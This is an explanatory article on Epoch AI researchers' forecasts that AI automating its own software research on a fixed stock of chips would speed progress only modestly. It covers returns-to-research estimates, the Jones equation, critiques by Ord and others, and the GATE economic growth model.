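# Epoch AI researchers' forecasts that AI improving its own software will speed up progress only modestly

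## What the forecasts are about

Since 2024, several researchers at Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that measures trends in artificial intelligence, have published forecasts of how much faster AI would improve, and for how long, if AI systems did all AI research but no new chips arrived. They have mostly expected AI to improve only moderately faster than it does now, or to speed up only for a short while. Some forecasters elsewhere expect years' worth of progress within months.

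The dramatic outcome is called a software-only intelligence explosion, or sometimes a "software-only singularity". "Software" here means algorithms, training methods and data, which is everything about an AI system except the machines it runs on. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), the researchers James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss why the restriction to software matters: an explosion that needed no new chips or factories would be faster and harder to govern than one that did. It would also be harder to achieve. Epoch AI's 2024 essay *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* treats a constant stock of computing power as the conservative case, because a growing stock would add to the research effort that better software contributed.

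### The feedback loop

The loop starts once AI systems can do what the human researchers at an AI company do: propose ideas, write code, run tests and interpret the results. The better software they produce lets the company get more out of the chips it already owns. It can train a more capable model, or run more copies of its current one because each copy now needs less computing. Either way, the company gains research effort, which improves the software further, and the cycle repeats with that better software.

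The rounds would not necessarily get faster. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, described two effects that economists have found in studies of research. Scientists build on past discoveries, which makes them more productive. They also make the easiest discoveries first, which leaves harder ones for later. An AI company that automated its research would face both effects. If its research effort grew quickly enough to outpace the rising difficulty, each round would take less time than the one before. If not, the rounds would lengthen and progress would slow down again, even with AI doing all the work. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls the first outcome "foom" and the second "fizzle".

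### Compute and software

Compute means computing power, which researchers count in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training compute is the amount used to train one model. Experiment compute is what researchers use to test ideas before and between the big training runs. These tests matter because many innovations that look good at small scale stop looking good at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and is cited by Anson Ho in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* in 2026. In an automated company, the AIs doing the research would also need chips to run on, which would leave fewer for experiments if the stock of chips were fixed.

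Ho uses "software progress" to mean a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, was trained with the same amount of compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho calculates from this comparison that software improved by a factor of two to five each year.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained through software. Suppose a company can afford a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and its researchers find a method that reaches the same capability with a quarter of the operations. A full-sized run with the new method then has an effective compute of 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the company also doubled its chips, the figure would be 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The forecasts about software-only progress are about how far the factor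 of four could grow if the number of chips stayed the same.

This measure can overstate progress toward new capabilities because some of the largest efficiency gains come from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities at about 3% of its training compute. That appears to be a gain of thirty times or more, but it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, and distillation alone does not produce capabilities beyond the larger model's. A company could therefore greatly reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities without gaining new ones at the same rate.

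A speed-up also has to be measured against the normal rate of progress, which nobody knows well. Ho's best guess is that software now cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of ten each year, with an 80% credible interval from two to fifty. Across the published estimates Ho collected for pre-training, the error bars run from 1.1 to 300. The rate is hard to estimate because companies rarely disclose their training compute and benchmarks go out of date too quickly to support a long series of measurements.

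### Returns to research, and what can replace what

The arguments rely mainly on two quantities from economics. One is the returns to research, usually written *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles once. If doubling the total research doubles efficiency, *r* is 1. If it quadruples efficiency, *r* is 2, and if it raises efficiency by only about 40%, *r* is one half.

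Returns of 1 are the threshold above which each doubling of total research takes less time than the last, and below which it takes more. This assumes that AI does all the research and that its research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency. Each doubling requires twice as much work as the one before. With returns of 1, the AI workforce also doubles in the meantime, so each doubling takes as long as the last. With returns of 2, the workforce quadruples, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. With returns of one half, the workforce grows by only about 40%, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last.

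This arithmetic assumes that research needs only thinking. The 2024 Epoch AI essay acknowledges this assumption and notes that experiments probably matter a good deal, and that better software may not greatly reduce the compute they need. If so, the simple model overstates the likelihood of an explosion. In the 2025 interview, Patel put the opposite case to Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher. Patel said that research needs experiments, and that every gain in efficiency lets a lab run more of them on the same chips.

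How much the fixed number of chips would slow progress depends on the other quantity, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that chips become twice as expensive relative to researchers. The elasticity is 1 if a lab's best response is to double the number of researchers per chip, 2 if it is to quadruple that number, and one half if it is to raise it by only about 40%, because extra researchers are of little use without chips to run their tests on.

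The elasticity of substitution between research labour and chips matters a great deal when one input grows a thousandfold and the other stays fixed. In the standard formula, the CES function, the way the inputs combine depends only on this elasticity and the importance of each input. At an elasticity of 1, every doubling of research labour raises output by the same percentage, however much labour there already is. Below 1, the inputs are complements, so each doubling of labour adds less than the one before, and output approaches a ceiling set by the chips. Above 1, enough labour could eventually replace the chips altogether, which hardly anyone would claim about AI research as a whole.

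Erdil said in the interview that if compute and research talent are complements, either one can be the bottleneck, so the fact that a small, well-run lab sometimes beats a rival with more chips does not prove that compute can't be a bottleneck. He compared this to an army, where excellent leadership is worth a lot but no general would get very far with only 100 people. Besiroglu conceded that the evidence on how strong the effect is in AI is poor. Measuring it would require increasing one input enormously while holding the other fixed, which companies rarely do because it wastes money.

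### Four things that can be modest

When a forecaster says that automated AI research would have a modest effect, "modest" can describe the peak speed-up, how long the speed-up lasts, the total efficiency gained by the end, or the probability that an explosion happens at all. A forecast that is modest by one of these measures may not be modest by another.

Which of two speedups looks more like an explosion can depend on whether they are compared by peak pace or total gain. Ho guesses that software normally improves tenfold in a year. Progress at ten times that pace for five weeks would produce roughly a tenfold gain, the same as one ordinary year. Progress at only twice the normal pace for five years would match ten ordinary years, a ten-billionfold gain.

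Each quantity also depends on different factors. The returns to research determine whether successive rounds of improvement get shorter or longer. The elasticity of substitution determines how soon a shortage of experiments starts to slow progress, so a loop could start fast and still end early. The total improvement is also limited because software can only become so efficient.

The people in this debate differ on how large a speed-up counts as an explosion. In a conversation with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, published in November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil described the software-only singularity as a loop that runs for many factors of ten before it stops and delivers something like "10 years of progress in six months", a twentyfold speed-up. In the newsletter, Ho is sceptical that software would improve by five factors of ten within a single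 year, which on Ho's own baseline is a fivefold speed-up. The comparison is rough, because Erdil spoke loosely and ten years of AI progress would normally include a great many new chips. A threefold speed-up in AI research would fall short of both descriptions but would still be a very large change for anyone working in the field. Ho thinks that progress would "definitely speed up".

The probability of a software explosion is a separate question from its size. In 2026 Erdil described the explosion as large but argued that the evidence does not justify much confidence that it will happen. The odds also depend on one's assumptions. In 2025 Patel asked how likely a software-only singularity would be if AI reached general human ability as early as 2027, and Besiroglu, a sceptic, answered "quite high". AI that reached this level so soon would have done so without much compute, so software must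 have been improving very fast.

### The researchers and their affiliations

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine-learning models, according to its *Making sense of AI*. It now keeps public databases on AI models, chips and data centres, runs benchmarks, and builds economic models of AI's effects. Its launch announcement listed seven founding members, including Jaime Sevilla, Besiroglu and Ho. Sevilla, the director, wrote in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the organisation takes no position on AI policy and that its staff hold diverse opinions.

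The forecasts come from individual researchers, including Erdil and Ho, who made them at different times, and Epoch AI has no forecast of its own. In a 2025 podcast, Erdil and Matthew Barnett compared when they expected economic growth to pass 5% a year and stay there for several years. Erdil's median was about 35 years away and Barnett's was 10 to 15, and Barnett thought the two of them were at opposite ends of opinion at Epoch AI. Many of the arguments about software-only progress appeared in *Gradient Updates*, which carries a notice that its posts give their authors' views and not necessarily Epoch AI's.

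The list also includes David Owen, a researcher at Epoch AI, and Parker Whitfill, who works outside it and has been both a critic and a co-author. One of Ho's papers on the speed of software progress assumed that all labs have equally good software at any given moment. Whitfill argued that this assumption was wrong and could badly skew the result, with true growth perhaps as much as nine times slower than estimated. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

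Three of the main authors are no longer at Epoch AI. *Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) announced in April 2025 that they were founding a start-up to build training environments and data for automating all work. Barnett had already left Epoch AI by then, Fortune reported, and Besiroglu, who had been its associate director, left to found the company. The founders were betting that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary jobs rather than from "geniuses in a data center". They had made the same argument as researchers, and now had a financial stake in it. The same announcement predicted explosive economic growth once machines can do all labour, which shows that their scepticism about a software explosion has little to do with scepticism about AI.

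Google has since hired much of Mechanize's staff. Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind in August 2026, according to a LinkedIn profile cited in Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), and Patel introduced Erdil as a researcher there that November. Erdil therefore made his most recent forecasts while working for one of the companies whose progress he was forecasting.

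## First estimates of the returns to software research (2024)

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated the returns to research in five kinds of software. Most of the paper compares statistical methods, but researchers on both sides of the debate about a software explosion have since used its estimates. The estimate for the chess engine Stockfish, which had the best data, was just below the threshold of 1, while the central estimates for the other four kinds of software were above it. The three concluded that an explosion was possible but that they had no strong evidence for one.

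### The Jones equation and the threshold

They used an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of a whole economy:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA<sup>−β</sup>E<sup>λ</sup>

Here A is the efficiency of the technology and E is the research effort, so the left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of efficiency. The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves and researchers use up the easier ideas. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a given effort produces.

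The returns to research, *r*, equal λ/β. This is the number of times efficiency doubles for every doubling of effort when both grow at steady rates, because rising effort must then exactly offset rising difficulty in the equation.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute, c. If A is the amount of research that each unit of compute can do, total effort is E = cA, and the equation becomes:

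(1/A)(dA/dt) = θc<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>λ−β</sup>

Efficiency is now the only thing on the right-hand side that changes. If β is larger than λ, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant and efficiency grows exponentially. If λ is larger (that is, if *r* is above 1), every improvement raises the growth rate, and solving the equation shows efficiency becoming infinite after a time of 1/((λ − β)g), where g is the initial growth rate of efficiency.

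Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and the curve that leads to it is a hyperbola. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity this way. Researchers use the hyperbola to describe a period of accelerating progress, and expect something the equation leaves out to end the acceleration.

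Two cases with λ = 1 illustrate the threshold. Growth stays steady only if research effort rises by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup> each time efficiency doubles, while the AI workforce doubles. At *r* = 0.83, effort would have to rise by a factor of 2.3, so the workforce falls short and each doubling of efficiency takes about 15% longer than the last. At *r* = 1.2, effort has to rise by a factor of only 1.8, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. If the first doubling took a month, the durations would be 1 + 0.89 + 0.79 and so on, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 9.2 months.

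The two cases diverge slowly. If the first doubling takes one month in both, efficiency would rise a thousandfold in about six months at *r* = 1.2 and in about 21 months at *r* = 0.83. A millionfold gain would take about eight months at *r* = 1.2 and almost nine years at *r* = 0.83. Whether the true value is above or below the threshold therefore matters most if software has a great deal of room to improve.

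Progress can also be fast when returns are below 1. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in which *r* = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year before progress slows substantially. They estimate, very roughly, that this is similar to a year of AI progress at the time, including gains from new hardware.

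### The chess engine

Stockfish is an open-source program that developers have been improving and measuring for more than a decade. When someone proposes a change, a network of computers called Fishtest tests it. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests completed per day.

They measured efficiency with Elo ratings, in which the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other. A chess engine also plays better with more computing time, so an Elo gain from better software corresponds to some amount of extra compute. They assumed that a gain of ΔE points multiplies efficiency by exp(ΔE/143). A version 99 points stronger than its predecessor therefore counts as twice as efficient, because the old version would have needed twice the compute to play as well. This gave them 255 data points, more than the minimum of four that the equation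 needs.

Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. To allow for this, the researchers fitted a version of the equation with random variation and sudden upward jumps. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48. By these estimates, doubling the amount of testing made progress about 31% faster, and each doubling of efficiency cut the progress from a given amount of testing by about 28%.

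The ratio of the two is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is a little more than one standard error away, so the estimate is weak evidence against an explosion. With the fitted λ of 0.39 instead of the worked example's 1, the slowdown would be gentler, and each doubling would take about 6% longer than the last.

A simpler method that economists often use, dividing the growth rate of the output by that of the input, would have led to the opposite conclusion. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the testing by 23%, which gives returns of about 2.4. But under the Jones equation, efficiency keeps growing for some time even if effort stays level. The ratio includes all of that growth as if the increase in effort had caused it, and here it overstated the returns almost threefold.

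The better estimate also has problems. It depends heavily on the conversion from Elo to compute. If a doubling of compute were worth 82 points instead of 99, the same data would put *r* at 1. Developers may also test more when they see promising ideas, in which case progress causes effort as well as resulting from it. Erdil and colleagues could not find a way to correct for this. They did find statistically significant evidence that testing affects progress (p = 0.004), but described it as weaker than they would like.

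The chess data also don't match the scenario of automated research, because Fishtest counts experiments rather than hours of thinking. Applying the chess estimate to an AI company requires assuming that the number of experiments would rise in proportion to the number of AI researchers, even though the company has no new chips to run them on.

### Four estimates from one data point each

For the other four kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. These were computer vision, which interprets images; reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by trial and error; SAT solvers, which work out whether a logical formula can be true; and linear programming, which finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints. The researchers measured effort by counting the people who had written papers on each subject, using OpenAlex, a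 catalogue of research publications.

| Software | Efficiency doubled every | Median *r* | 90% interval | Simple ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months (2012–2022) | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months (2015–2019) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years (1997–2018) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years (1998–2018) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

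One growth rate is too little data for ordinary curve fitting, so the researchers used Bayesian inference. They began with a deliberately vague assumption about *r*, with a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.027 to 37.5, and updated it on that growth rate. In computer vision, this narrowed the range to between 0.82 and 2.42.

One observation can narrow the estimate of *r* this much because extreme values fit it badly. Efficiency in computer vision doubled about 13 times in ten years, while the number of authors, judging by the simple ratio, doubled about nine times. With that much extra effort, efficiency should have doubled roughly once if *r* were 0.1 and about ninety times if *r* were 10.

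A single observation cannot show whether the Jones equation describes the field, because some version of the equation will fit any one growth rate. It also cannot separate λ from β. For computer vision, the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0. The medians are also fairly close to the simple ratio of growth rates, which was badly wrong for chess. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor in these four fields, only SAT solvers would remain above the threshold.

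The estimate for SAT solvers is the least reliable of the four, although it is the highest and the only one whose interval lies wholly above 1. It depends on a two-year doubling time for algorithmic efficiency, which nobody had measured directly. Erdil and colleagues inferred that doubling time from another paper's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

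The data for two of the other fields measure the wrong kind of efficiency. Under the substitution E = cA, the workforce doubles when each AI researcher needs half as much compute to run. But the computer vision data measure the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs in order to learn. More efficient training does not by itself let a company run more copies of a model, but it does let the company train a better one, which Eth and Davidson think makes an explosion more likely.

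Much of the disagreement between sceptics and believers at this stage was about how to interpret the same five estimates. Epoch AI's essay on the paper gives the most weight to chess because its data are best, though it calls returns above 1 in software "very plausible". Eth and Davidson think computer vision is more relevant to frontier AI than the other four, and conclude that the returns are probably above 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025) also draw heavily on the 2024 estimates in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

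### Why the three saw no strong evidence for an explosion

The returns to software research look high compared with those for the US economy. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) reported that keeping up with Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer chip density, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues estimated the returns for the whole economy at about 0.32. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the same data and got about 0.25. At these values, doubling total research raises productivity by only 19% to 25%.

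The figures for the economy are themselves uncertain. Productivity and the number of researchers rose almost in parallel between 1948 and 2014 (correlation 0.974), which makes it very hard to tell how much one affected the other. The 67 yearly figures provide only about as much information as three independent ones for estimating λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). The comparison suggests that software is unusually responsive to research, but it can't establish how much more responsive it is.

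Even with high returns, Epoch AI's researchers did not expect an explosion, because the simple model leaves out experiments. Past data can't easily correct for this, because hardware and software improved together. Epoch AI's essay suggests that faster chips let researchers try more complex algorithms, some of which then made software more efficient. If so, part of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers came from growing compute. All five estimates come from years in which hardware was improving rapidly, so none shows what researchers could achieve if it stopped improving. The main dispute of the following year was whether more AI labour could make up for a lack of experiments.

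These doubts apply to software improving while the stock of compute stays fixed. The three thought growth would probably accelerate if compute could grow as well.

### Later criticism of the method

One of the three later co-wrote *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which extended the approach to language models but argued that both the data and the equation were unreliable.

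Counting papers in one field misses ideas that come from another. For example, language models commonly use residual connections, which draw heavily on work in computer vision. A broader count of research effort would probably have grown more slowly, since academic research has expanded less quickly than the AI companies. The same improvement in software would then have come from fewer doublings of effort, which would raise the estimated returns. Researchers who use an average growth rate for output must also assume that progress was constant, although the arrival of reasoning models may have sped it up.

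Ho and Whitfill also find some of the fitted exponents unrealistic. In the 2024 results, the median λ is above 1 in all four fields with a single data point. For SAT solvers it is 2.1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than four times as fast, as if they never got in each other's way. The hope is that errors in λ and β largely cancel in their ratio, *r*. Even if they do, any forecast of how fast progress would be is still unreliable, because it depends on λ itself.

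A more basic objection is that the equation has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Jones wrote it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In a software explosion, the research workforce might grow by several factors of ten within a few years. A thousand times as many researchers would immediately make progress a thousand times as fast if λ = 1, or about 15 times as fast with the chess value of 0.39. Either way, the equation does not account for experiments that take time to finish or discoveries that have to come in sequence.

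The equation also includes the number of researchers but not their ability. Ho and Whitfill observe that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably change little. People usually have in mind AI that becomes more intelligent, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one much cleverer researcher is worth. The answer could raise the returns considerably, but intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower them. Ord thinks the efficiency model gives something like a lower bound, since an AI company could always make its systems smarter as well as cheaper to run.

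Ord's own objections are mathematical. In the Jones equation, the growth rate depends on a fixed power of efficiency, so the returns stay the same however far software improves. If the power isn't fixed, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because the returns might rise or fall later. Ord would still count a measured value above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion. Outcomes near that threshold are also extremely sensitive to small differences, and measurements of AI progress are rough. The chess estimate, 0.83 give or take 0.15, is both near the threshold and rough.

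The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but AI companies improve their systems in rounds, each of which takes time. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and proves that a singularity is impossible unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. In the example with *r* = 1.2, if the first doubling of efficiency took two months, the forty-first would take about 14 hours. A company could keep to that schedule only if it completed its rounds ever faster or gained ever more from each one. If rounds have a minimum length, ever larger gains can still make growth faster than exponential, but efficiency stays finite at every date.

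Ord thinks each round of improvement very likely has a minimum length. An AI system might redesign the tools around a model in seconds, but those changes alone would soon stop helping, and better ways of pre-training a model take months to develop. Progress could plausibly accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, settle at a fast exponential pace once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off. This would not necessarily be safe or manageable, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report how long each round currently takes, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

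## Models of economy-wide growth (March 2025)

The researchers who saw no strong evidence for a software explosion had already argued that AI might make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. The two positions are compatible because a growing economy can build more chips, factories and power plants, while a software explosion would have to happen on a fixed stock of chips.

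### AI workers that an economy can build

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines growth as explosive if the world's annual output is more than 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, so a quick recovery from a disaster doesn't count.

The models start from a common explanation of why growth sped up over most of history. A richer economy could feed more people, and more people produced more goods and ideas, which made the economy richer. This loop broke when rising incomes stopped leading to larger families. AI workers could restore it, because an economy can build as many of them as it can pay for.

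Erdil and Besiroglu express this with a simple equation for output:

Y = AK<sup>γ</sup>

Here Y is output, A is productivity and K is capital, which now includes the computers that AI workers run on. The exponent γ is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Productivity follows the Jones equation, so when growth is steady it rises by *r* per cent for every 1% rise in research spending. If the economy invests fixed shares of its output in capital and research, 1% more output leads in time to a further γ + *r* per cent. Growth therefore accelerates if:

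γ + *r* > 1

For software on fixed chips, *r* alone had to be above 1. In a whole economy, *r* only has to make up the difference between γ and 1. Economists often assume that γ is 1, since a second copy of every factory and worker should produce as much as the first, and then any positive returns to research are enough. With Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32 for the US economy, γ has to exceed only 0.68, and with the 2024 reanalysis's lower figure of 0.25, only 0.75. Returns far too low for a software explosion are therefore high enough for an economic one, provided that AI can replace nearly all human labour and nothing essential, such as land or energy, stays fixed.

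The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed the wider literature and similarly found that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth in a wide range of models, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

The second argument in the 2023 review does without technological progress altogether. If AI workers are cheap enough, the economy can grow by more than 30% a year simply by building more of them. Using figures for the US economy, Erdil and Besiroglu derive the highest price at which this works:

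price per AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s<sup>10/7</sup>

The share of output that the economy saves and invests is s. They estimate the price from the human brain, which by one estimate does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Hardware this fast cost about $15,000 at the time, so an economy would have to save about 20% of its output, an ordinary rate for a Western country. Delays of a few years in putting the investment to use would reduce the growth rate only slightly.

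The result depends heavily on the comparison with the brain. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computing, it would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to save all of its output. By design, the calculation excludes cheaper chips and better software, either of which would lower the cost.

A third argument is that growth could be explosive for a short time if AI took over many tasks within a few years, because output would jump to a much higher level. Erdil and Besiroglu also examined nine counterarguments and found none decisive. They thought regulation could prevent explosive growth, but probably only with lasting global coordination. They gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warned against much confidence in that figure because it relies on growth models applied far outside the conditions in which economists have tested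 them.

### GATE, from investment to output

In March 2025, Epoch AI turned this loop into the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, a detailed simulation that anyone can run online. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as a tool for comparing scenarios, with dozens of settings that users can change. The other contributors included Ho, Sevilla and Barnett.

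In each simulated year, an imaginary planner who knows how AI will develop divides the world's output between consumption and four kinds of investment: ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research. The planner chooses the split that gives people the most benefit from consumption over the long run.

Spending on chips adds to the stock of compute, but costs rise sharply when compute is added quickly. At the model's default settings, adding as much compute in one year as already exists costs ten times as much as it would if production could expand freely. About 30% of the stock wears out each year.

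Software research follows the Jones equation with an added ceiling:

(1/S)(dS/dt) = θS<sup>−β</sup>I<sup>λ</sup> × (1 − log S / log S<sub>max</sub>)

S is software efficiency, which starts at 1 in 2025, and I is the money spent on software research. The last factor slows progress as S approaches its maximum, S<sub>max</sub>. If the maximum is 10,000, software that is 100 times as efficient as in 2025 improves at half the pace it would with no maximum. Hardware research follows an equation of the same form. Better software immediately makes every existing chip more useful, while better hardware affects only newly bought chips.

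The planner uses part of the world's effective compute to train the largest AI model and the rest to run AI workers. Running a model for longer can partly make up for less training, up to about a 300-fold reduction in training compute at the default settings.

The effective compute used in training determines which tasks AI can do:

| Setting | Default | Range offered to users |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run at the start of 2025 | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
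| Effective compute to train AI that can do every task | 10<sup>36.5</sup> operations | 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Share of tasks AI can do at the start | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Maximum software efficiency (2025 = 1) | 10,000 | 50 to 100 million |
| Substitution between tasks (ρ) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |

The share of tasks AI can do stays at 10% until effective training compute reaches about 10<sup>30.5</sup> operations. After that, each tenfold increase adds roughly another 15 percentage points, until AI can do every task at 10<sup>36.5</sup>. The number of AI workers on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute one worker needs, which is a billion times greater for the hardest tasks than for the easiest. One AI worker doing the hardest task would need about a million dollars' worth of 2025 chips, so hardware and software have to improve greatly before the last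 tasks are worth automating.

Human and AI workers together perform the economy's tasks, which combine through a CES function. The default ρ of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so the tasks are complements and the ones that AI can't do hold back the rest. Their combined output, T, then joins ordinary capital, K, to produce the economy's output:

Y = AT<sup>0.65</sup>K<sup>0.35</sup>

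The last step returns to the first, as the planner has more output to divide the following year.

In the equations, the tasks that still need people limit growth, so even unlimited AI labour produces only a finite gain until AI can do everything. With unlimited AI workers for every automated task but no additional capital, automating half of all tasks doubles output and automating 90% raises it tenfold, if the people who lost those tasks stop working. If they move at once to the remaining tasks, which is the default assumption, output rises about threefold and 45-fold respectively.

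In GATE, once AI can do everything, the economy can accumulate labour like any other capital. Output then grows in proportion to what the economy builds, and growth levels off at a high rate because the model treats productivity outside AI as constant. The *GATE* paper explains that adding research into general productivity would, for many settings, make consumption grow without bound, which its optimisation method can't easily handle. Its conclusion lists the levelling-off among the predictions that need further testing. GATE's results are therefore weak evidence about growth after full automation, and its growth rates for that period could be too low.

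Before that point, some of GATE's assumptions make growth too fast. Real investors don't know how AI will develop, and companies have little reason to pay for research that mostly benefits their rivals. Optional settings account for both, and the research setting makes the planner undervalue research, by a default factor of eight. GATE also leaves out any shortage of training data.

### No software-only loop

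GATE includes the main elements of a software explosion, but not the feedback loop in which more capable AI directly speeds up software research. Its equation for software research takes money as the input, and a given sum buys the same amount of research however capable AI has become. More efficient software helps research only by making the economy richer, which increases how much it can spend. According to the paper, this version also leaves out AI doing the kinds of research that raise general productivity.

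More money also has a small effect on software progress in GATE. GATE takes the exponent from the chess data in the 2024 estimates, rounds it to 0.4, and multiplies it by 0.35 because research labour does not rise in proportion to spending. With the resulting λ of 0.14, doubling the research budget makes software improve only about 10% faster, and increasing it tenfold makes software improve about 38% faster. A simulation with these settings can't produce a software explosion, so the absence of one in its results is not evidence against a software explosion.

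The ceiling on software efficiency could matter more. The paper's table of settings gives 10,000 as the default, but the explanation below it gives 100,000. The researchers call the number highly speculative. They estimated that software for language models and computer vision had improved about ten-thousandfold since 2014, and thought another ten-thousandfold gain was more likely than not. Their comparisons with the brain and with the theoretical minimum for recognising images suggested room for much larger gains, of ten or twelve orders of magnitude.

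By a rough calculation, if the world stopped adding AI chips, training AI able to do every task would take a century, even if software reached the default ceiling at once and every chip did nothing but training. GATE puts the compute available for AI in 2025 at about 10<sup>28</sup> operations a year. Software at the default ceiling would multiply that by 10,000, making it worth 10<sup>32</sup>. The training would need about 10<sup>34</sup> operations, after allowing for the most that longer running times can contribute. With the higher ceiling of 100,000, it would take ten years.

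The result depends even more on how much computation is needed to train such an AI. The default comes from Cotra's 2020 estimates, which compared AI training with the computation done by brains and by evolution. At the low end of the range that GATE offers, 10<sup>33</sup> operations, the time falls from a century to about 12 days. Software alone would be enough under some of GATE's settings but not others, so the model can't be used to settle the question.

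### How much growth came from research

Later that month, Erdil and Barnett argued more directly against focusing on research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argued that AI would contribute more to the economy by doing ordinary jobs than by doing science, even after it could do both.

Erdil and Barnett relied on growth accounting, which divides past growth among its sources. US labour productivity, the output from each hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. About half of that came from workers having more capital. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the part that additional capital and more skilled workers don't explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 points of this to research funded by private companies. They added 0.2 for public research, based on an estimate by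 the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens that it accounts for a quarter of total factor productivity growth. Together, public and private research contributed about 0.4 points, or a fifth of labour productivity growth. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge account for much of the rest.

The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private research. Erdil and Barnett estimate that a 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, about five times as much as a 1% increase in research does. They still think an AI that did only research would be very valuable and would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But if the same AI could also do most other work, they expect its largest effect to come from a "general automation explosion".

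The one-fifth figure is probably too low, even for the past. Companies buy new machines partly because research has made better ones possible, but growth accounting credits the resulting growth to capital. In the standard growth model, with GATE's capital share of 0.35, each percentage point of productivity growth eventually adds about another half point through additional capital. Counting that effect raises the contribution of research from 0.4 points to about 0.6, or a third of labour productivity growth, which is still less than half.

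Past shares are a poorer guide to where AI workers would be most useful, which depends on how much each additional worker adds. If AI supplied extra workers equal to 1% of the workforce, they would raise output by 0.6% in ordinary jobs, by Erdil and Barnett's figures. The economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so the same workers would increase the number of researchers by about 20%. If research depended only on labour, this would eventually raise output by a little over 2%.

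This advantage shrinks as the number of AI workers grows. If there were as many AI workers as human ones, they would raise output by about 52% if they all did ordinary jobs and by about 44% if they all did research. So Erdil and Barnett could be right about an economy full of AI workers, even if the first AI workers would be more useful in research. Companies might still choose ordinary work from the start, because most of the benefit of research goes to others.

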